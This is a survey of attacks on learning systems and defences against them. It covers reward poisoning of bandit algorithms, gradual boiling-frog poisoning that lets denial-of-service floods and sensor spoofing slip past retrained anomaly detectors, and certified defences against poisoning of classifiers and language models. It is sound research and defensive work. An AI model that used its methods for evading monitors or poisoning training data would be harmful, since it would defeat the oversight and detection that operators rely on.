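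Xu and colleagues conclude that switching to the stronger Blum-Mansour rule usually lowers a player's own payoff, although it raised the payoff in their first-price auction and made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma. They attribute the losses to slower learning. In the battle of the sexes, the faster learner settles on its preferred action first, and the slower one has to follow. When they raised the Blum-Mansour learning rate to compensate, the difference in that game almost disappeared. In the second-price auction, the Blum-Mansour player then did better than a player using exponential weights, though the higher rate seems to have made it the faster learner. None of the opponents planned ahead, so these experiments measure how much payoff a player loses by using the stronger rule, but not how much the rule helps against manipulation.

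Two protected players may also both be tempted to abandon their rules. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown and Schneider (2023) prove that a player facing a no-swap-regret learner can often earn significantly more by giving up its own no-swap-regret rule and taking the optimizer's role, which means committing to a strategy. This holds in almost any game without a pure Nash equilibrium, an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

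A more basic limit is that the Stackelberg outcome may be bad for the learner. In the Top-then-Bottom game, honest commitment also leaves the learner with zero. In pricing, the Stackelberg value is what a monopolist earns from its best fixed price. In the earlier auction example, fixed prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 each earn the seller 300 over 1,200 rounds, but they leave the buyer with 300, 150 and nothing. A buyer with low profile swap regret prevents the seller from earning more than 300, but if the seller sets a price of 1, the buyer is no better off than under manipulation.

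A learner can benefit from being manipulable. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024) studies an employer that offers a worker the same contract for a while and then pays nothing for the remaining rounds. A mean-based worker keeps working for some time after the pay stops, because effort still has the better record over past rounds. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2024) cite a proof that both sides do better in some contract settings if the worker uses a manipulable rule.

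They also prove that no other rule does at least as well as a no-swap-regret rule against every possible optimizer and strictly better against some. Exponential weights lacks this property in some games. Infinitely many other rules have it, however, so a learner with a good guess about its opponent's payoffs can choose a rule tailored to that opponent. It can start from the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes that this opponent would pick and that also benefit the learner, while keeping its ordinary regret low. If the guess is wrong, the additions may let a different opponent profit from manipulation.

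## How much tampering with rewards does it take to control a bandit algorithm?

An attacker who can edit the rewards that a bandit algorithm records can control almost all of its choices with very little editing. Each arm gives a random reward around a fixed mean. Unlike the opponents in the earlier games, this attacker falsifies the rewards before the learner sees them. The amount of tampering is the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards.

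### Making the other arms look worse

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) starts with an attacker that knows every arm's mean reward and wants the learner to play an inferior arm, the target. In the oracle attack, the attacker leaves the target's rewards unchanged. Whenever the learner pulls another arm, the attacker lowers the reward so that this arm looks worse than the target on average. To the learner, this looks like an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm.

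The attacker alters rewards only when the learner pulls an arm other than the target. A learner whose regret grows like log T can pull arms that look clearly worse only about log T times in T rounds, because each such pull adds to its regret. The total tampering therefore also grows like log T, and it is smaller when the learner is better at avoiding bad arms.

UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, scores each arm by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger for arms it has tried less often, and plays the arm with the highest score. Over T rounds, it pulls an arm whose mean is Δ below the best at most 8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3 times on average. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, two arms have means of 0.9 and 0.5, and an attacker wants the learner to play the worse arm for most of 100,000 rounds. The attacker changes every reward from the better arm to 0, so that arm appears to be 0.5 worse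 than the other. UCB1 then pulls it at most about 370 times on average, and the attacker changes rewards by a total of at most about 335. In the remaining rounds, the learner earns an average of 0.5 per round instead of 0.9, losing about 40,000 in total. Over ten million rounds, the limit on the average total change would rise only to about 470.

Most of this tampering comes early, since the bound for the first 1,000 rounds is about 225 pulls. Smaller edits would require more tampering in total. If the attacker lowers the better arm only to 0.4, UCB1 may pull it 9,200 times, and the bound on the tampering rises to 4,600. Raising the target's rewards instead would mean adding at least 0.4 in almost every round, or about 40,000 in total.

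Lowering the other arms' rewards works less well if the target's own reward is close to the minimum. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, consider an attacker that adds fake records, such as fake reviews, to the history a learner starts from. The fake rewards must stay within the permitted range, so the attacker can't make the other arms look much worse than a target near the bottom of that range. They prove that even the lowest-cost attacks on UCB must then devote a fixed share of their cost to promoting the target, although the total cost is still sublinear.

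### Attackers that don't know the means

An attacker that doesn't know the arms' mean rewards could subtract the same amount from every non-target reward, but this works only if the amount exceeds the largest gap between a non-target arm's mean and the target's. In the example, subtracting 0.3 lowers the better arm's apparent mean to 0.6, which is still above the target's. The learner keeps playing the better arm, even though the attacker subtracts about 30,000 in total.

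The attacker can do better by learning the arms' average rewards itself, which it can do accurately because it sees each reward before changing it. Jun and colleagues' attacker uses this approach against UCB and ε-greedy (which plays the arm with the best average but sometimes picks one at random). It lowers each non-target reward just enough to keep that arm's recorded average below the target's by a safety margin. The total change to the rewards is still of order log T.

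Liu and Shroff's *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) presents an attack that works without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. When the learner picks an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward by the largest gap between the two arms that its data make plausible, which is the difference between their average rewards plus an error margin for each. Against any algorithm with logarithmic regret, the total change to the rewards grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. In simulations against UCB, however, the attack changed rewards by much more in total than the one Jun and colleagues had tailored to that algorithm.

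Liu and Shroff also consider an attacker who can edit a news site's log for the day before the site updates its algorithm overnight. They ran 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 records each, and every attack succeeded. Measured by root mean square, the edits were less than 10 per cent of the size of the original rewards for ε-greedy and less than 2 per cent for UCB.

If rewards have no lower limit, controlling UCB takes even less tampering. In the attack from Zuo (2020), *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, the attacker pushes an arm's average so low in its first few pulls that the bonus can't make up for it. The total tampering grows only like √(log T), and Zuo proves that no attack on UCB can succeed with much less. Against ε-greedy, an attacker still needs about log T, because the algorithm keeps trying every arm at random, however low its past rewards.

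### Algorithms built for hostile rewards

An attacker can also control EXP3, even though its regret bound holds when an adversary chooses the rewards, by altering the rewards so that the target appears to be the best arm. Ma and Zhou (2023) show in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* that if an algorithm's regret over T rounds grows like T^α, an attacker who knows only α can make it play the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds. For EXP3, α is 1/2. The total change to the losses is of order T^α if the target's loss always stays below the maximum by a fixed margin, and at most of order T^((1+α)/2) otherwise.

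Ma and Zhou tested this with two arms over a million rounds. The target arm had a loss of 0.5 in every round, and the other arm had none. Without an attack, EXP3 chose the target arm in 1.5 per cent of rounds. They also attacked a robust version of EXP3, designed to withstand a chosen total amount of tampering.

| Learner | Tampering it was set up for | Rounds spent on the target | Tampering used |
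|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3 | none | 98.5% | 14,500 |
| Robust version | 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 |
| Robust version | 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 |
| Robust version | 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 |

The attack required more tampering against the robust version, but the attacker had no limit on tampering and exceeded the amount the designer had planned for every time. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the robust version's guarantee, which holds only up to that amount.

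### Before or after the choice

All of these online attackers see which arm the learner has pulled before they change the reward. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, study a weaker adversary. It knows the learner's past choices and the current probability of each arm being pulled, but it must decide how to change every arm's reward before the learner draws an arm. Its corruption budget, C, limits the sum of the largest changes it makes to any arm's reward in each round. For an adversary that sees the learner's choice first, C limits the total change to the rewards of the arms pulled.

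Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 0.5, the others give nothing, and the adversary's budget C is 100. An adversary that sees the learner's choice can hide the good arm by changing its reward to 0 each time the learner pulls it, which the budget allows 200 times. A learner that tries the arms in rotation takes about 2,000 rounds to exhaust this budget, and it loses about 900 in reward because it spends 1,800 of those rounds on arms that give nothing. An adversary that acts before the choice has to change the good arm's reward in every round, because it doesn't know when the learner will pull it. Its budget runs out after 200 rounds, in which a learner choosing at random loses about 90.

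Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, use the same idea to prove that an adversary that sees the learner's choice can force a loss of order KC on any learner with K arms. Against the weaker adversary, a loss of order C is unavoidable. If one arm gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, the adversary can make them look identical for C rounds, so the learner has to guess and loses C/2 on average.

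Having to act before the learner chooses an arm handicaps the adversary only if the learner randomises. UCB is deterministic, so an adversary that knows UCB's records can predict its next arm and save its budget for rounds where tampering is useful.

Many real attackers probably see the algorithm's choice before they act. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of bots that search for a term to trigger a competitor's advertisement and then don't click on it. Such a bot can see which advertisement appeared before deciding whether to click, so it has more power than their model allows.

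### Algorithms that withstand corruption

An elimination algorithm pulls its arms in rotation and permanently drops any arm whose average is clearly below another's. By corrupting the first log T or so rounds, an adversary can make it drop the best arm. If the learner knows C, it can protect itself by waiting longer. After n pulls, tampering can have moved an arm's average by at most C/n, so the learner adds C/n to its usual error margin. Wang and colleagues show that its regret is then of order

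KC + Σ (log T)/Δ

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and Δ is each one's gap from the best. This works even if the adversary sees the choice. The drawback is that the learner pays for the extra caution even if nobody attacks.

Lykouris and colleagues avoid having to know C by running about log₂ T copies of the elimination algorithm, which they call layers.

1. In each round, pick layer number ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), using layer 1 for any probability left over.
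2. Let that layer pull the next arm in its rotation and update its own records.
3. If a layer drops an arm, drop the arm from every lower-numbered layer as well.

Layer 10 runs about once in 1,024 rounds. The adversary can't tell in advance which rounds those will be, so if the total corruption C is 1,000, the layer receives only about one unit of it in expectation. The lower layers settle on an arm quickly but may choose the wrong one, and the higher layers correct them later. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is of order KC × Σ 1/Δ.

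*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) reduces this bound to KC + Σ 1/Δ. Its algorithm divides the game into longer and longer phases. An arm that looked bad in one phase gets fewer pulls in the next, but always some, so it can recover. The algorithm bases its estimates only on the previous phase, which limits how long old corruption can do harm. With ten arms, gaps of 0.1 and a C of 100, the older formula gives 90,000 and the newer one 1,090, ignoring constants and logarithms.

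A 2021 algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin removes the remaining factor of K. Its expected regret is of order C + Σ (log T)/Δ, which can't be improved much against an adversary that acts before the learner chooses an arm. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) extends this work to learners that update only a few times. With nine updates in a million rounds, its bound multiplies C by about three.

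### Options described by features

A news site has too many articles to learn about each one separately. A linear bandit describes each option with d features, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights. In the contextual version, the available options change from round to round, for example with each visitor. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the best bounds for a learner that knows C are as follows:

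| Problem | When the adversary acts | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | before the choice | d√T + √d × C |
| Fixed weights, contextual | after the choice | d√T + dC |
| Weights that an adversary changes every round | after the choice | d√T + dC |

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) prove the first bound in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* and show that no deterministic algorithm can achieve it. The second comes from He and others (2022), whose algorithm gives less weight to observations of options whose estimated rewards are still uncertain. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) extends this work to rewards that are occasionally extreme.

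*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) proves the third bound. Algorithms for changing weights usually divide each observed reward by the probability of the choice, so that rare choices count fully. An adversary can wait until the learner makes a choice that had a 1 per cent chance, and each unit of corruption is then multiplied by 100. Di and Gu limit how far any one reward can move the estimates. With ten features and a million rounds, this cuts the part of the bound that doesn't depend on C from about 31,600 to 10,000. For general sets of options, however, the number of options the method has to handle grows exponentially with d, and nobody has yet found an efficient algorithm with the same bound.

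If C is unknown and the adversary acts before the learner chooses, the best bounds for contextual bandits depend on how the options change. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) proves a bound of d√T + d^1.5 × C for options that follow a Markov chain, meaning that the next set is drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the current set. For options that change arbitrarily, an earlier bound is d^4.5 × √T + d^4 × C.

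Shared features can also limit what the attacker can do. If the target's features are halfway between those of two other options, a linear learner always gives the target their average value, so the attacker can't make it look better than both. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives a test for such obstacles in problems where the learner takes several steps in a row. In environments that fail the test, no attack with a sublinear budget can make a standard no-regret algorithm follow the target plan almost all the time.

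### What robustness costs

Robust bandit algorithms withstand attacks that would control other algorithms, but they have higher regret when nobody attacks. Wang and colleagues state a theorem, adapted from earlier work, that if an algorithm's regret without an attack is R, an adversary that sees its choices can force a linear loss with a tampering budget of order R. To withstand a larger budget, a learner has to keep trying arms that look bad, which raises its regret without an attack because those arms usually are bad.

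In the example with means of 0.9 and 0.5, the learner could use an elimination algorithm that adds C/n to its margins, with C set to 335. With Wang and colleagues' margins, and ignoring chance variation, the two learners compare as follows over 100,000 rounds.

| | UCB1 | Elimination prepared for C = 335 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with no attack | at most 230 | 1,200 |
| Loss if the attacker spends 335 | 40,000 | at most 1,600 |
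| Cost of making the better arm look worth 0 until the learner abandons it | 335 | 2,000 |

The learner prepared for tampering gives up about 1,000 in reward to avoid losing 40,000. But an attacker that changes rewards by a total of 2,000 can still make it permanently stop choosing the better arm.

If the learner doesn't know C and the adversary sees its choices, the best bound of this form that Wang and colleagues prove is √(KT) + KC², which gives no useful guarantee once C reaches about √T. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) finds the same limit for linear bandits and shows that it applies to any learner with near-optimal regret when there is no attack. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, which an attacker can reach by changing one reward in a thousand from 1 to 0.

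An adversary that alters rewards before the learner chooses an arm does much less damage for the same amount of tampering if the learner randomises well. To keep the 0.9 arm looking no better than the 0.5 arm in all 100,000 rounds, it would have to change rewards by a total of 40,000, about as much reward as the learner would lose.

Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, set no budget for the attacker and let it adapt to the defence. Their defender knows the general form of the attack and learns after each round how well it did on the true rewards. It can then tune its defence with regret of order √T compared with the best fixed setting. A defender who sees only the tampered rewards can't use this method.

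Even a learner with low regret on the true rewards may favour the attacker's product. Ma and Zhou give the example of two products that customers click on equally often. A site that always shows the same one loses no clicks, so a bound on regret does not protect the seller of the other. A learner with a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds could also show, in every round, a product whose average reward is 0.001 below that of the best one.

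## How does gradual poisoning move a detector that keeps retraining?

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when activity departs too far from it. Normal activity changes over time, so operators often retrain their detectors on recent data, leaving out anything that raised an alarm. An attacker can exploit this by sending data that is unusual, but not unusual enough to raise an alarm. The next version of the detector treats that data as normal and accepts slightly more unusual data, so the attacker can go further in the next round. Security researchers call this a boiling-frog attack, after the story of the frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up.

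The attacker only has to add to the detector's records, which anyone who can send traffic to the monitored network can do. It doesn't need to edit existing records, as the attackers of bandit algorithms did.

### Hiding a flood in network traffic

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested gradual poisoning on data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. The detector measured the traffic on 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. The detector found four such patterns using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. It raised an alarm when a measurement was too far from any mixture of the four.

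The attacker in the study wanted to launch a denial-of-service attack by flooding one route through the network with traffic, without setting off the alarm. During the week before the attack, it added junk traffic to that route from a single site it had compromised. PCA learns patterns from the variation in traffic, so making the route's traffic more erratic shifts those patterns towards that route. The flood then resembles the variation that the detector has already learned.

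Without poisoning, the detector missed 4 per cent of attacks. Adding an average of 4 per cent to the traffic on the route's links doubled the miss rate, and adding 10 per cent raised it to 24 per cent. Sending more junk traffic when the route's own traffic was above average worked better than sending it in random bursts.

A 24 per cent chance of evasion means the detector would still catch the attacker about three times out of four. A more patient attacker, who increased the poisoning by 5 per cent a week, had a 50 per cent chance of evasion after three weeks. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) describes the trade-off for the attacker, who needs much less junk traffic but a moderately longer campaign.

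Giving the detector more than four patterns did not help. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, therefore developed a detector that replaces PCA with a more robust way of finding the patterns. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) also describe it in *Integrity Attack Case Study*. Ordinary PCA squares every deviation, so a few large bursts can dominate the result, whereas robust methods limit how much extreme measurements count. The new detector resisted the poisoning and raised significantly fewer false alarms than the PCA detector when both had learned from poisoned data. These experiments don't rule out that a longer or better-planned campaign could succeed.

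### Moving the centre

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates exactly how far a patient attacker can shift a simpler detector. The detector represents each piece of data as a point, takes the average of past points as its centre, and accepts anything within a distance r of that centre. The attacker wants it to accept a target point outside that distance. The attacker's best move is always to send a point at distance r from the current centre, in the direction of the target, because the detector would reject anything further out.

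How much each of these points moves the centre depends on how the detector weighs its history. Suppose it starts with n clean points. If all history counts equally, the first attack point moves the centre by about r/n, but later ones move it less and less because the history keeps growing. After i attack points,

distance moved ≤ r × ln(1 + i/n)

If each new point instead has a fixed weight of 1/n, every attack point moves the centre by the same amount, and

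distance moved = r × i/n

With 1,000 clean points at the start, the attacker needs roughly this many points of its own:

| Distance the centre moves | All history counts equally | Each new point has weight 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 3r | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5r | 147,000 | 5,000 |

The attacker's effort grows exponentially with distance in the first case and only linearly in the second.

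The detector with full memory is safer, but it adapts very slowly to real change. Suppose normal activity shifts to a new level, close enough to the old one for the detector to accept it. The detector with fixed weights moves its centre 90 per cent of the way there after about 2,300 new points, however long it has been running. The detector with full memory needs nine times as many new points as it has already seen, which is 9,000 if it has seen 1,000 and 9 million if it has seen a million. It can't adapt faster only to real change, because real change and poisoning both appear as a run of acceptable points on one side of the centre.

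A detector that keeps a fixed number of points has to drop one whenever it adds another. If it drops the oldest point or a random one, the attacker's progress stays linear. Dropping the point most similar to the new one preserves variety in the data. In simulations by Kloft and Laskov, this slowed the attacker when the data had few dimensions, but with many dimensions the attacker progressed even faster than against fixed weights. They also attacked this version with real web requests, starting from 250 clean ones. The attacker never had to send more than 35 per cent as many requests to get an exploit accepted.

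### Limiting the attacker's share

The table assumes that the attacker supplies all the new data. Usually, ordinary data keep arriving too and pull the centre back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the data and the detector uses fixed weights. Each attack point pushes the centre outward by r/n, and each ordinary point pulls it back, on average, by 1/n of the distance it has already moved. The two effects balance when the centre has moved by

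r × ν/(1 − ν)

On average, the attacker can't move the centre further than this, no matter how long it continues. If it controls 5 per cent of the data, it can move the centre by only about 0.05r. To move it by 5r, it would need to control 83 per cent. This is a much stronger guarantee than full memory gives, and the detector can still adapt to real change.

The formula depends on the detector accepting all ordinary data, wherever the centre is. In practice, ordinary points start to fall outside the boundary as the centre moves away from them, and the detector then stops learning from them. If the centre moved by more than 2r, the detector would reject everything it used to consider normal. Kloft and Laskov deal with this by monitoring false alarms. If the detector would reject more than a share α of ordinary data, the operator restores a safe earlier version and temporarily stops updating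 it. The average movement is then at most

r × (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

If the attacker controls 5 per cent of the data and the false-alarm limit is 0.5 per cent, this is about 0.058r, compared with 0.053r under the simpler formula. However, a large, genuine change in traffic also causes false alarms, so this rule can stop the detector from updating when it most needs to.

Tightly limiting how far the detector can move does not always stop an attack, because some attacks need to move it only slightly. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of web exploit against a detector that had learned from real requests. The exploits lay only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the boundary, so by the formula an attacker needed to send 5.5 to 15.2 per cent of the traffic. In a simulation with an exploit at the upper end of this range, the attack failed with 14 per cent of the traffic and succeeded with 16 per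 cent. Sending 15 per cent of the traffic to a popular website could be expensive, but on a site with little traffic, a simple script might be enough.

### What planning adds

The attacker doesn't need to plan ahead against the detector with a moving centre, because the step that moves the centre furthest now is also best in the long run. This changes if the attacker is penalised for each alteration, or if early data affect the learner differently from late data.

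*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treats poisoning as a control problem, much as Deng and colleagues treated manipulation in games. The attacker sees each piece of data before the learner does and can alter it. In every round, the attacker is penalized for the size of the alteration and for how far the learner's model is from the one the attacker wants. It tries to keep the total penalty low, with later rounds counting slightly less. It knows how the learner updates but not what data will come next.

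1. Use the data seen so far to guess what future data will look like.
2. Plan the alterations for a set number of rounds ahead.
3. Make only the first of these alterations.
4. Observe the next piece of data and plan again.

Engineers call this model predictive control and use it to run chemical plants, among other things.

In one test, the learner had to find the centres of two groups of numbers, which were really at −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push them out to −3 and +3. Over 500 rounds, the attacker's total cost depended heavily on how far it looked ahead:

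| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3,643 |
| Minimises the cost of the current round (greedy) | 3,372 |
| Plans 100 rounds ahead | 1,265 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker reduced its total penalty by only 7 per cent. A large alteration adds more to the penalty than it removes in the same round, so the attacker made only small ones, which hardly affected the learner. The planner accepted a high penalty at the start, making large alterations that quickly brought the estimates close to its target. It then needed only small ones to keep them there. Knowing the future data would have reduced its penalty by almost nothing more, so keeping the order of the data secret is a poor defence.

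Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in ten real data sets. In several of them, the planner's costs rose for about 50 rounds and exceeded those of an attacker that did nothing, before the planner's early actions began to lower them. Planners that looked only 20 rounds ahead behaved partly like the greedy attacker.

The best time to attack also depends on how the learner updates. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies an attacker that knows the whole stream of data in advance but can change only a limited number of examples. The learner sorts examples into two classes and adjusts its rule a little after each one. The attacker tries to make the learner misclassify as many new examples as possible.

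When only the final rule mattered, the attacks mostly changed examples near the end of the stream if the learner's adjustments stayed the same size or shrank slowly. Learners whose adjustments shrank quickly were the most vulnerable, and attacks on them mostly changed examples near the beginning, because these learners barely responded to later ones.

Keeping old data protects a detector if that data is clean, but it also preserves any poison already there. Older data made the detector in the centre calculation safer because it started with 1,000 clean points. If it had started with only ten, about 1,500 attack points would have been enough to move its centre by 5r, even with full memory. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no small group of examples has much influence, such as averaging the learner's rules over the second half of the stream so far, but they did not test whether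 this works.

### A detector that was harder to move

Some detectors have resisted slow poisoning much better than the PCA detector did. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal data reconstructs similar data well and unusual data badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm.

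The test data came from a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore, built for security research. An attacker who controls a sensor there might report that a full tank is nearly empty, so that the plant keeps pumping and the tank overflows. The attacker first sends readings that move gradually from normal towards the false value. The researchers retrained the detector after each step and added a poisoned reading to the training data only if it raised no alarm. The attacker knew everything about the detector and its training schedule but could falsify only the sensor readings. The plant's controller and the detector received the same false values.

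The attacker failed to hide any of the ten attacks at full size. When the researchers made the attacks smaller, four went undetected, at about a third to 70 per cent of their original size. Adding two more related sensors to the detector's input blocked three of them. The fourth had needed no poisoning because, at its reduced size, it was already below the alarm threshold. A stricter threshold blocked it.

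Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the laws of physics protected the detector. The water level in a tank depends on the flow into it, so a false level has to be consistent with readings that the attacker doesn't control. They also suspect that the network was small enough to have too few adjustable parameters to learn the false pattern without misjudging normal data. In tests with artificial signals, hiding even a moderate deviation took more poisoned samples than there were clean ones.

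They describe their detector as more robust than image and malware classifiers, but they did not test it against the PCA detector on the same data. Their failure to find a successful attack also doesn't prove that none exists. Later in 2020, however, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai reported in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* that the same two kinds of attack were effective on both artificial and real plant data, and proposed ways to mitigate them. They also point out that an attacker who doesn't know the retraining schedule can estimate the longest likely interval between retrainings and wait longer than that between steps.

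### How slow is slow enough?

Since then, researchers have worked on certificates, which bound the harm that any poisoning within stated limits can do. They have also worked on measuring when a monitor detects slow change. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) measured this with four simulated robots. A neural network learned to predict each robot's next sensor readings, and a monitor raised an alarm when the predictions became unusually poor. After 300 steps of normal operation, Hong added a steadily growing error to the robot's velocity readings.

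The monitors almost never detected drift below a certain rate and almost always detected it just above that rate. This sharp threshold appeared with all three types of monitor and with small and large networks, but its position varied. For one robot, it ranged from about 0.0003 to 0.004 per step, depending on the monitor's settings. The accuracy of the network's predictions was a poor guide to the threshold's position, so an operator would have to measure the threshold for each system.

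None of the monitors detected an error that rose and fell in a regular wave. Hong concludes that this kind of monitoring cannot detect such errors, but the wave was also much smaller than the steady drift it was compared with. At a setting of 0.01, the steady error grows to 7 by the end of a run, while the wave never exceeds 0.01, so size may explain part of the difference in detection. Even a detectable drift can be too fast for the monitor to help. At a rate of 0.05, a one-legged robot fell over after an average of 25 steps, before any monitor had raised an alarm.

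Hong did not retrain the network on the false readings, so this was not poisoning. If an operator did retrain it, the threshold would probably limit how fast the attacker could shift the readings. Slower drift would raise no alarm, and each retraining would make the drifted readings the new baseline, from which the attacker could shift them further.

Hong tried to detect slow drift with CUSUM, a classical test that adds up small deviations from a fixed baseline. It raised false alarms more than 95 per cent of the time when there was no drift, because the prediction errors wandered on their own and the test counted that as change too.

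## What can be proved about a model trained on a poisoned data stream?

For some models, researchers can compute a certificate, which is a proven limit on the harm from poisoning, without knowing which training examples are bad. A typical certificate guarantees that a classifier would still give a particular image the same label if an adversary had added or removed up to nine training examples. It covers every attack within that limit, whereas the experiments on retrained detectors tested only specific attacks.

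### Counting votes

A simple voting scheme from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, produces certificates for almost any kind of classifier.

1. Sort the training examples into k separate parts, using a rule that depends only on each example's own content. Adding an example then can't move any of the others.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. To classify a new input, let all k models vote and take the most common answer.

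Each example influences only one model, so adding or removing an example changes at most one vote. Suppose nine models vote 7 to 2 that a message is spam. Two bad examples could at worst make the vote 5 to 4, and the adversary would need a third to change the answer. The certificate for this message is 2, which is half the winner's lead, rounded down. The same guarantee means that if the data already contain up to two bad examples, removing them wouldn't change the answer.

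A certificate cannot exceed half the number of models. Splitting the data into more parts therefore allows larger certificates, but leaves each model with less data.

| Task | Parts | Accuracy without poisoning | Changes that at least half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 training images) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
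| Photographs in ten categories (50,000 training images) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs in ten categories | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

For the photographs, the best certificate covers poisoning of less than 0.02 per cent of the training data, and splitting the data further makes the models too inaccurate to agree. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn from as few examples as possible.

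Certificates cover many more changes if the adversary can change only the labels, because every model can then learn from all the images without their labels. With the training data split into 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's photograph classifier was 89 per cent accurate, and its classifications of at least half of the test images were certified against 392 false labels.

### Voting on text

Language models are harder to certify because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects all the later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token before any of them moves on to the next. The method can certify either that poisoning wouldn't change the text at all or that it couldn't produce a particular harmful text.

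In one test, Ghitu and Wicker built a system to choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter language model on each. For the typical request, an adversary would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to change the system's choice. The system chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent without fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds, though with enough processors they could all run at once.

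Results were weaker for free-form answers. Ghitu and Wicker trained models of up to four billion parameters on people's preferences between answers, with the data split into 20 parts. If nine examples were changed, the basic voting method could guarantee even the first token for only 10 to 46 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. Voting did far better against a real attack that altered a tenth of the preference data, which is much more than any certificate with 20 parts could cover. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 49 per cent of the time, and voting reduced this to 6 per cent.

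Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning without Peeking*, worked with a larger model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, and adjusted at most about 266,000 numbers. In each round, their method compares two versions of the model and keeps only the result of a majority vote. An adversary can change that result only if the vote is close. With s voters, b rounds and up to m corrupted votes per round, the researchers bound the chance that the final model changes at

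b(2m + 1)/√(2πs)

The training improved the model's maths, but the bound is useless at the scale of the experiments. The voters were in effect 7,473 maths problems. With one corrupted vote in each of 150 rounds, the formula gives an upper bound of about 2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. A bound below 1 per cent would need more than 300 million voters.

Voting certificates hold only up to a total number of bad examples, like the corruption budgets for bandits, so a patient adversary can eventually exceed that limit by adding more. One bad example a day would exceed the tool-calling system's typical certificate in about eight months. Collecting more honest data wouldn't raise the limit unless the operator also trained more models.

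### Limiting time instead of numbers

An adversary that can post unlimited material online, or run many accounts, may still be unable to backdate its posts. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) therefore measures an attack by how long ago it started and how long it lasted, and puts no limit on the number of poisoned examples.

Their defence trains a new model each period on only recent data and takes a vote among the latest k models. Suppose each model learns from one month of data and the last 24 models vote. An attack that began 11 months ago can have affected at most 11 of them, so it can't overturn a unanimous vote. If each model learned from 12 months of data instead, one bad month could affect 12 of the 24 models.

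Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 news headlines from 71 months, which the models sorted into 41 categories. A fixed language model turned each headline into numbers, and only a linear classifier was trained on them. With 24 monthly models, the certificates covered a sizable share of test headlines against attacks that had begun as much as 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. Even without the defence, accuracy was only 54 per cent.

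Using only recent data works better for some subjects than others. A model trained on the latest month sorted 59 per cent of world news headlines correctly, compared with 26 per cent for one trained on the latest year. For travel headlines, the model trained on the latest year did better, sorting 62 per cent correctly compared with 52 per cent for the other.

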